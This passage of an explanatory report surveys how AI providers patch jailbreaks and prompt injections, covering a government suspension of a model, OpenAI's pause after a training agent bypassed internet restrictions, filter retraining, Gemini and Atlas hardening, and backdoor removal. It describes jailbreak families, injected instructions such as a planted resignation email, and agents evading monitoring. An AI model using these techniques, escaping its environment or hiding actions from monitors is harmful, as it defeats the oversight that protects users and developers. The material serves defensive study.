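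The two sides also gave incompatible accounts of the hours before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes without giving details of the problem, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release after taking part in the testing. These claims come from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't verify them.

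More than 80 security specialists supported Anthropic in an open letter asking for the controls to end. Steptoe quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people use these models. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, Rep. Liccardo's office called the order an apparently significant new use of these powers and asked what it meant for other AI companies.

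Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models supports the company's account of what the jailbreak in the Amazon report achieved, and nobody has published evidence for the officials' broader claim. But the comparison covers only the outputs in that report, and a determined attacker might have taken the technique further than Amazon's researchers did. That possibility justified urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a model offline for 19 days. Nationality was a poor criterion in any case, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

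Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, and its competitors' models. But those who had moved work to Fable 5 in its first three days had to move it back without warning. Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer.

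### What the new filter did

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company says the answers in the few cases that get through may contain some information, but too little detail to help an attacker.

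The figure measures success against one known technique, and Anthropic has not published the number of attempts or how far it varied the wording. The rate against attackers who adapt to the new filter may be much lower. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the government acted, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

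The new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Its statement of 12 June had acknowledged that many users already found the safeguards too broad, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also mentions those complaints. An increase of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate would affect 5,000 more requests in every million harmless ones. Programmers whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer, but from Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

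This arrangement resembles Simplex, with the classifier as monitor and Opus 4.8 as the simpler controller. But nobody has verified that Opus 4.8 is safe, and Anthropic found in its tests that it could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. A user whom the classifier sends to Opus 4.8 may therefore get much the same help. The fallback is useful against requests for skills that only the newer model has, but according to Anthropic, the Amazon technique never elicited such skills.

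### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's stopgap later that year applied to models still under development. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the scope as "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a finished model to get answers. It is unclear from this wording whether the pause covered all training or only training with tools, but the press generally assumed it covered all training.

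This was broader than OpenAI's first response to the attack its agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it responded then by pausing inference in its research clusters for runs with abilities such as executing code. It also acknowledges that the security work delayed its research and cost a great deal.

The stated conditions for ending the September pause were that OpenAI confirm it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Engineers added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted the environment's network lookups to an approved list. They also began deploying more detection. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

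The automatic stop also failed during the incident, and staff were unsure whether they should stop the run themselves. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* had described OpenAI's rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries, under which the responsible teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule applied here, they took about five times as long. Even with a strict written rule, a pause is a weak stopgap if it depends on someone who is unsure whether to act.

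ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI counted the pause as 11 days, so it began on the day of the incident. OpenAI's red-teaming had used AI agents to look for ways out of the restricted environments. The agents found configuration mistakes and previously unknown flaws in open-source components, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it.

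OpenAI judged for itself that it had met its conditions, and announced the resumption only on 23 October. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified this. A government body had at least tested Anthropic's new safeguards before Fable 5 came back. However, OpenAI set out its conditions for resuming work in advance, whereas Anthropic's customers had no public conditions for judging when the model might return.

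Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, so the main harm from the pause was probably lost research time. That makes such a pause much easier to order than withdrawing a public product.

### How long reported flaws stayed open

Providers have seldom shut down a public assistant while they fixed a prompt-injection flaw, and some fixes have taken months.

| Flaw | Report to the provider | State of the repair | Time from report to repair |
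| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | First attempt in April, complete in May | Four to five months |
| Three flaws in Claude | Before publication in March 2026 | One repaired at publication, two in progress | Unknown |
| Data leak in Grok | 3 June 2026 | None by late August | More than 12 weeks, if xAI has repaired it at all |

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, interviewed Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, which had reported EchoLeak. Gruss thought Microsoft took a very long time to fix a flaw of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them took a while. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack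 on an AI agent* differs slightly, reporting that a quick patch was ready by April but the new findings delayed it.

If TechSpot is right, Microsoft had to choose between releasing an incomplete patch and waiting for a better one. An early patch would have protected customers against the reported attack, but it might have drawn attention to the flaws that remained. Aim stayed silent until Microsoft had finished, which lowered the risk of waiting.

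TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reports that the security company Oasis found three flaws in Claude. An attacker needed all three for the full attack. One let hidden instructions into a conversation, another let stolen data out, and the third made it easier to lure victims. When Oasis published its findings, Anthropic had fixed the first and was still working on the other two. Fixing one flaw is a sensible stopgap because it blocks that full attack. But new ways to inject instructions keep appearing, and until Anthropic fixed the second flaw, an attacker who had read the findings could have combined it with a new injection method.

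Grok, xAI's assistant, has the worst record of the three. Researchers at Adversa AI reported through HackerOne that a malicious web page could make it leak the user's name, approximate location, subscription details and current conversation. *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that the flaw was accepted as genuine but that the researchers heard nothing about a fix and got no answer when they wrote again on 4 and 10 August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data, and Xakep found neither a patch nor a temporary safeguard at the end of the month.

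Adversa's researchers made 20 attempts from June onwards and succeeded in about 40% of them. Most of the others failed because Grok made mistakes in following the instructions, not because a defence stopped them, so a more capable model might have leaked data more often. The data left through Grok's browsing tool, so temporarily limiting the addresses the tool could open, or asking for the user's approval, would probably have stopped the leak that Adversa demonstrated. Either measure would have made Grok less convenient for users who wanted it to follow links.

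Adversa had also used a related technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini, but did not report it because Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less well, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both. A provider can fix a weakness without outsiders knowing when or how, and lists of published dates omit such repairs. Slow cases are also more likely to make news, so these three and the ChatGPT repairs that took from seven to nearly twelve weeks probably make the industry look slower than it is.

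Still, the different responses to Fable 5 and Grok are hard to justify by the harm at stake. Fable 5 went offline within hours over a jailbreak, even though other models could reproduce the jailbreak's known results. Grok kept leaking private data for at least eleven weeks after its developer learned of the flaw, and the developer didn't even limit its browsing tool during that time.

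## Updating the filters around a model

Closing an exit or removing a tool limits what an attack can achieve, but malicious emails still arrive and the model still follows the instructions in them. The provider usually updates the filters next, because it can do so without changing the model's weights. Cisco first adds a quick text-matching rule, then deploys a retrained classifier days or weeks later.

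### Text-matching rules

Cisco writes its rules for YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to recognise malicious files. A rule lists words, character patterns or byte sequences and specifies which combination counts as a match. For the email assistant, a rule might block any message that contains both the phrase "forward the last ten emails" and a run of invisible characters. A given message always produces the same result under the same rule.

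This makes a rule update's side effects fairly easy to predict. Swanda and colleagues explain that Cisco runs each new set of rules over every prompt in its database and compares the matches with those of the previous set. Engineers can then inspect the stored prompts that the new rules would treat differently. Rechecking the whole filter system also takes little computation, because the classifiers haven't changed and Cisco can reuse their stored scores. Engineers can't take these shortcuts with a retrained classifier, so they need to examine much more traffic.

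Rules work best on attacks that people copy. If someone posts a jailbreak on a forum and a thousand others paste it with their own question at the end, a rule that recognises the fixed part will stop nearly all of those attempts. It will miss an attack that a language model rewords for every victim. Cisco also uses rules to correct its classifiers. When a new classifier keeps making the same mistake in testing, engineers can adjust the rules to compensate instead of retraining it.

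Trained classifiers generalise better because they learn what many attacks have in common, but they still often miss attacks unlike any in their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) illustrates this with a small test of a version of Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, on 100 harmful requests, each disguised in three ways. The paper concludes that such filters need continual updates to cope with attacks they have not seen.

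Engineers need examples of an attack to update a classifier, but few exist when the attack is new. Cisco therefore makes its own, using software that rewrites a collection of harmful requests with each new technique analysts add, including techniques that spread an attack over several messages. How well this works depends on how much a classifier can learn from a few real examples and many artificial ones.

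### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured exactly that. They started from the observation that researchers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release. Instead of looking for a filter that nobody could break, they asked how quickly a developer could recover. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer observes a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check, such as a human review, can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it.
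2. A language model reads the jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new one that uses the same strategy for a different harmful goal. It makes 1,000 such attempts for each strategy.
3. The developer adds harmless queries, so that the defence also learns what to let through.
4. The developer updates the defence with the combined examples.

They tried five defences in the last step:

| Defence | How it uses the examples |
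| --- | --- |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and revises any pattern that also matches a harmless query |
| Guard fine-tuning | The developer trains the input classifier further on the attacks and harmless queries |
| Embedding | Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple statistical model learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts |
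| Guard few-shot | The classifier stays as it is, but sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new input |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder of the rules, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt |

The regex defence is an automated relative of Cisco's rules.

The benchmark used six families of jailbreak. For each family, Peng and colleagues also prepared a variant that they excluded from the defence's training, to imitate an attacker who modifies an old method after an update.

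| Family | What the attacker does | Unseen variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the request until the target complies | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task such as completing a table or a program | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
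| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards the forbidden subject | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses Morse code |

The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2. To measure the effect on honest users, the researchers counted refusals on WildChat, a public collection of user queries to ChatGPT.

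Guard fine-tuning did best. After a single example from each family, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Regex also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but its performance dropped much more on the variants, as one would expect from a method that matches text.

Most of the improvement came from generating more attacks. When the classifier trained only on the observed examples, repeated to fill the training set, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across familiar attacks and variants. With 1,000 generation attempts per attack family, the average fell to about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest generating model with the strongest lowered attack success by only about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next. A provider in a hurry should generate more examples before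 looking for a better model to write them.

Some of the generated "attacks" were harmless. One imitation of Skeleton Key was a question about how to build a household warning device for emergencies. If many such prompts are labeled as attacks, the classifier may learn to block ordinary questions. Peng and colleagues reset its threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been, and refusals on WildChat rose only slightly. But the classifier had also trained on WildChat queries, which they acknowledge probably helped. Its false-positive rate could be considerably higher for a company whose users write about other things, and a later update to the model may make the threshold wrong again.

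In the same experiment, the ordinary many-shot attack never got past the Llama Guard 2 classifier, so the researchers added a sentence to each example to tell the classifier that the message was safe. This worked because the classifier is itself a language model and tends to follow instructions, which means a provider that adds such a filter gives attackers a second model to manipulate.

### What later work found

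These 2024 results are for models that nobody would now choose for a new product, and the defender had already caught one attack from each family. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test. The company took about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier classifier, and split them by date. It generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, a 20-fold reduction. This is stronger evidence than Peng and colleagues' test on prepared variants, because people wrote the later attacks. But the testers were attacking the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how they would have attacked the new one after seeing it.

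According to the report, creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days more. In the invented case of the email assistant, engineers spent 42 hours building the retrained classifier and 72 testing it. If these steps took one hour and two hours instead, the exposure window would shrink from 192 hours to 81, and thefts with the classifier alone would fall from 1,920 to 810. Detection and release would then account for 78 of the 81 hours, so speeding up the training further would have almost no effect.

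After the fast update, the classifier blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Few users ask such questions, so the change would barely affect the average over all traffic, but a biologist would notice it. Anthropic expected to correct this by generating more harmless examples of advanced biology, which would probably work but would require another round of training and checking.

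Production systems may also need more than one example of an attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter from Sangfor, a security company, that defenders update when they find a new jailbreak technique. They collect techniques from customer feedback, internal exercises, preprints and security forums, and provide a description and at least 30 examples of each. If a new attack reached the email assistant ten times a day and the provider recognised a third of the attempts, the provider would need nine days to collect 30 real examples. Its team can shorten this by writing some examples itself, but those may leave out whatever made the real attack work.

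Sangfor's defenders also look for harmful subjects that the filter never learned to recognise. Requests about these subjects may be plainly worded, with no disguise for a classifier to detect. Software groups similar cases, and people then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. Generating more jailbreaks wouldn't help here, because the gap is in the subjects the filter covers, not the attack methods it recognises.

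A provider also has to decide whether to retrain a filter regularly or only when a new jailbreak technique appears. In an experiment in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a classifier trained on the first month of data eventually became ineffective because jailbreaks had changed. They changed fairly slowly, which supports regular retraining on recent traffic. For radically new attacks, the paper proposes a separate monitor that relies on what all jailbreaks have in common, an attempt to get round the model's safety policies. In the experiments, this monitor was less accurate on familiar attacks than a continually retrained classifier, so it makes more sense as an addition than as a replacement.

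### When one answer is enough

Peng and colleagues write that rapid response works better when each failure does little harm and the attacker has to keep using the jailbreak, because the developer then has time to repair the filter before much damage accumulates. They add that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

Suppose an attacker's project requires 60 answers from a model, spread evenly over 90 days, and the developer closes each jailbreak within three days. One jailbreak yields two answers, so the attacker has to find many more to finish. Someone who wants one piece of malicious code needs the jailbreak for only a few minutes, so a three-day repair doesn't stop them. An attacker who expects the repair may ask all 60 questions in one afternoon. This fails only if later questions depend on what happens after earlier ones are answered,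 such as the results of a laboratory experiment.

Thefts from the email assistant fall between these cases. Each theft takes seconds and nobody can undo it, so a fast repair doesn't help the first victims, but it does protect everyone the attackers haven't reached yet. This is valuable when criminals send the same message to thousands of users, but useless when they target one chief executive's mailbox. The provider can protect such a user better by restricting what the assistant may do than by updating its filters quickly.

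### How Anthropic uses rapid response

Anthropic has applied the method to a threat that it believes meets this condition. Its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards apply to models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes three parts: making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that succeed, and improving the defences in response. The company expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the answers detailed and correct.

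The 2025 safeguards report divides repairs into two tiers. Adjusting the classifiers can often be done in 1 to 10 days. An attack that reveals a more fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The choice depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good the answers it produces are, how much the repair would cost the company and how much it would disrupt honest users. Anthropic predicted that publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer.

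In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it launched the new classifiers. So the prediction held, but with no known public jailbreak to repair, fast repairs weren't the reason. Bounty hunters and outside testers did report jailbreaks privately, and these were a better test of the company's speed. They took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. The February report repeats the four considerations for choosing a repair but gives no times, so outsiders can't tell whether "longer" meant two weeks or four months.

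Two other changes in that report affect how quickly Anthropic can repair its filters. Anthropic had reduced its emphasis on offline monitoring for this kind of harm, so it probably depends more on people to report new jailbreaks. It raised the top reward for a universal jailbreak from $26,000 in 2025 to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month took part. It also generally runs a separate bounty to test a significant change to the classifiers before releasing it. This is a better check than a fixed set of prompts, but it must add considerably to the one or two hours the 2025 report gives for evaluation.

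Anthropic assumes, with some doubt, that sustained help is much more likely to matter than a short conversation. But a person might obtain a detailed plan in one session and carry it out over several months without further help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is a serious possibility, because a single conversation could get someone past a step they are stuck on. Anthropic says it is less confident that its safeguards would reduce the risk if short conversations are enough. If thezvi is right, the case for rapid response is much weaker for the harm that Anthropic chose it to address.

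An updated filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its weapons classifiers had not run on conversations from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that roughly 50,000 people had access. The February risk report, published during the gap, describes periodic inventories of the products on which the safeguards run. Retraining the classifiers during that period, however quickly, would not have protected those 133 million chats.

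Updates can make a filter stricter or more lenient. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the Amazon report blocked more harmless requests, but a later version of the model's biology classifier triggers on many fewer harmless questions than the one at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Such corrections matter for security as well as convenience, because users who are repeatedly blocked will look for ways round the filter or move to a model without one.

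### Attackers who adapt

All the success rates above come from attacks collected before the update. Peng and colleagues chose one variant per family in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. They warn that attackers who learn how the method works may find ways to exploit its weaknesses. If the examples come from public traffic, attackers could also try to corrupt the training data.

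Evidence from 2025 supports this concern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Swanda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hackett and others in which altering the characters in a prompt got past many prominent filters, with success rates of up to 100%. These results don't show that every deployed filter fails this badly.

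Both the best filters and the attacks on them have improved since then. CNAS reports that by January 2026, Anthropic's methods had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. thezvi reads Anthropic's August risk report as showing that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels are. Even a long, well-funded test by one group can therefore miss what another group would find.

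This is a good argument against treating a 240-fold reduction as lasting protection. It is a much weaker argument against rapid response, which assumes from the start that attackers will break the filter again. What matters is how long they need to do so compared with how long the provider needs to respond. If attackers take *a* days to break each updated filter and the provider then takes *r* days to detect and repair the break, the system is open for this share of the time:

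*share of time open = r / (r + a)*

If a filter lasts two days (*a* = 2) and a repair takes five (*r* = 5), the system is open 71% of the time. Cutting the repair to one day reduces that to 33%, even if the filter is no harder to break. With a five-day repair, each new filter would have to last 45 days to meet Anthropic's prediction that the system would be open one day in ten.

Defenders answer that they can also make *a* larger by increasing the effort each new jailbreak takes. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four managed all eight. Those four took about 50 hours each on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. Most of the successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than an unprotected model would have given. Anthropic adds that training against one kind of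 jailbreak can help against kinds that weren't in the classifier's training data, so the effort required should rise with each repair.

The faster a provider fixes a jailbreak, the more work an attacker has to do for each day of use. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of skilled work and lasts 50 days, that is one hour of work for each day of use. If the provider fixes it after five days, it is ten hours. Few people would keep that up for months, especially if they could collect a reward for reporting the jailbreak instead.

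I find this reply convincing for universal jailbreaks, with some reservations.

People spent these hours attacking a classifier that Anthropic never deployed. The company notes that its deployed classifiers are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat. Each attacker also needs less effort if several share a jailbreak, or if software does most of the searching.

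The reply is much less reassuring for the email assistant. A thief needs only one wording that gets one kind of message past the filter, not a universal jailbreak. He can find it by opening an account and sending malicious emails to himself. The provider can slow him down by reviewing any account that receives too many blocked messages, but he will still know that his wording works before he tries it on a real user.

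## Retraining or editing the model itself

Filters examine text entering or leaving the model, but some attacks look ordinary at both points. An injected instruction may simply ask the model to reply to a colleague, then do its damage thirty steps later. Filters are also little use against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the input looks harmless. And anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. In such cases the developer has to change the model itself. For prompt injection, a more basic reason to change the model is that filters don't make it any better at telling instructions from data. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, based on their work at Google DeepMind.

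Changing the weights is usually the slowest repair. If retraining and checking take three weeks while thieves rob the email assistant's users ten times an hour, 5,040 thefts will occur before the new version is ready. A developer therefore needs stopgaps, or has to find the weakness before attackers do, as OpenAI tries to do for its browser agent.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model views web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. Soon after the launch, outside researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's method for finding and repairing such weaknesses:

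1. OpenAI trains a language model as an attacker, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that succeed. Success here means getting the browser agent to carry out a harmful task.
2. While working on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before settling on a final version.
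3. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. The agent learns to ignore the injected instruction and continue with the user's task.
4. Engineers study the successful attacks for ways to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards.
5. The company releases the retrained agent and the changed safeguards. By 22 December, when it published its account, it had sent a new version to all Atlas users.

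Reinforcement learning suits training an automated attacker because a task such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and it may be clear only at the end whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over criminals because it can see the agent's full reasoning.

In one attack, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instruction as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. This would have been hard for an output filter to catch, because people do send resignation letters and nothing in this one need have looked malicious. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it doesn't say in its account whether the agent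 asked in this case.

OpenAI reported that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. But OpenAI published no attack success rates for the agent before or after training, no figures on side effects, and no time from discovery to release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the update stopped most new attacks or only a few, or whether the agent now ignores legitimate requests in emails, such as a colleague's list of changes that the user has asked it to make.

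Finding an attack first gives a developer more time to test, but only until an outsider finds it too. If there is a 1% chance each day that an outsider finds it, the chance over three weeks of testing is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. That may be acceptable for a flaw that exposes calendar entries, but probably not for one that lets strangers send money.

OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* compares this with the National Cyber Security Centre's warning of the same month. Some outsiders doubt that retraining addresses the real problem. Charlie Eriksen, an Aikido Security researcher interviewed in Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, thinks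 red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic. He wants much clearer limits on what such systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI itself advises users to give agents narrow tasks and limit their access to logged-in accounts. Eriksen is probably right about the cause, but retraining could still prevent many attacks without removing it. Google DeepMind has published more measurements of how well retraining works than OpenAI has.

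### What retraining did for Gemini

To build training examples, Shi and colleagues first wrote a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and handles private data. They then used automated attackers to find injections that made the model leak the data. Finally, they generated safe answers to the same conversations by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only the answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added reinforcement learning against attacks.

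The researchers then ran new attacks on the updated model, trying to extract a passport number. Two of their methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, generate injections in ordinary language and improve them by trial and error. Another, Beam Search, looks for effective strings of seemingly random characters.

| Tool and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
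| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. The calendar results are the better test, because the training examples included the email tool but not the calendar. Beam Search stopped working on the calendar. TAP worked almost as well as before and needed half as many queries to find its injection. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the training. They had already noticed that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so a developer can't count on a more capable model to be safer.

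They also tried 1,799 old prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and they acknowledge that without new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Filters have the same problem with adaptive attackers.

Adding a warning to the prompt worked better than retraining against TAP on the calendar. The researchers put the warning at the end of the prompt, after the untrusted text, and it told the model not to reveal private information. This reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the retrained Gemini 2.5, so most of the protection against this attack came from an instruction that an engineer could write in minutes. The warning may also block legitimate requests, such as sending private data to a user's accountant, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against attacks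 that need several tool calls. Even so, a provider should try it before waiting weeks for new weights.

The report claims no noticeable loss of ability as a side effect, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which was level with other leading models. That score is reassuring about the overall quality of the answers, but a model can keep its rank while failing at particular tasks it used to handle.

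### Fine-tuning on known failures

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. In the simplest version, engineers collect inputs the model failed on, write the answers it should have given, and train it on those. OpenAI and Google did this on a large scale. A smaller team can do it in hours with an open model, though the model may not improve on inputs that differ much from the examples.

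In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, a preprint under peer review, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted backdoors in two small open models, each with about four billion weights, and tested ways to repair them. When a hidden trigger appeared, a model would insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into computer code. One repair was to add the trigger to ordinary requests and fine-tune the model on normal answers.

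The repair removed the insults almost completely, but the model still inserted the secret key in 84% to 91.5% of cases. The training examples were general requests, so the model had probably learned to ignore the trigger in general conversation but not when writing code. The average attack success rate over all six backdoors was about 29%, which understates how badly the repair failed on two of them.

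Fine-tuning also changed how the models responded to harmful requests unrelated to the trigger. In the version based on Google's Gemma 3, the share of harmful answers fell by 21 percentage points after one repair and rose by almost 19 after another. Both repairs used the same method, so an engineer could not have predicted the direction of the change from earlier repairs.

### Editing a stored fact

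Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, while model editing tries to change a single association and leave everything else alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found evidence that GPT models recall facts about a subject in certain middle layers, while processing the end of the subject's name. One matrix in each of these layers works roughly like a lookup table. Its input, called the key, is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and its output, called the value, represents what the model has learned about that subject.

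Suppose an engineer wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME replaces the matrix *W* with

*Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ*, where *Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

- *k* is the key for "Space Needle". ROME averages it over short random texts that end with the name, so that the edit doesn't depend on one sentence.
- *v* is the value that leads the model to answer "Paris". An optimisation program searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
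- *Wk* is the value that the old matrix returns, so *v − Wk* is the correction needed.
- *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *k* by its inverse, *C⁻¹*, steers the edit away from patterns that many other subjects share.
- The denominator scales the correction so that the new matrix returns exactly *v* when it receives *k*.
- The raised *T* turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column *Λ* by this row gives a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column.

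The formula also shows where side effects come from. For another subject with key *q*, the matrix's output changes by

*(v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀq) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

If the fraction is zero, that subject is unaffected. If it is 0.1, the subject receives a tenth of the correction meant for the Space Needle. Subjects with keys similar to the Space Needle's are therefore at the greatest risk.

In the original tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits nearly always took effect and carried over to 96.4% of reworded prompts. For related subjects that should not have changed, the model rated the true answer as more likely than the inserted one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this figure to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool. It edits one fact at a time, in one direction only, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark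 is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

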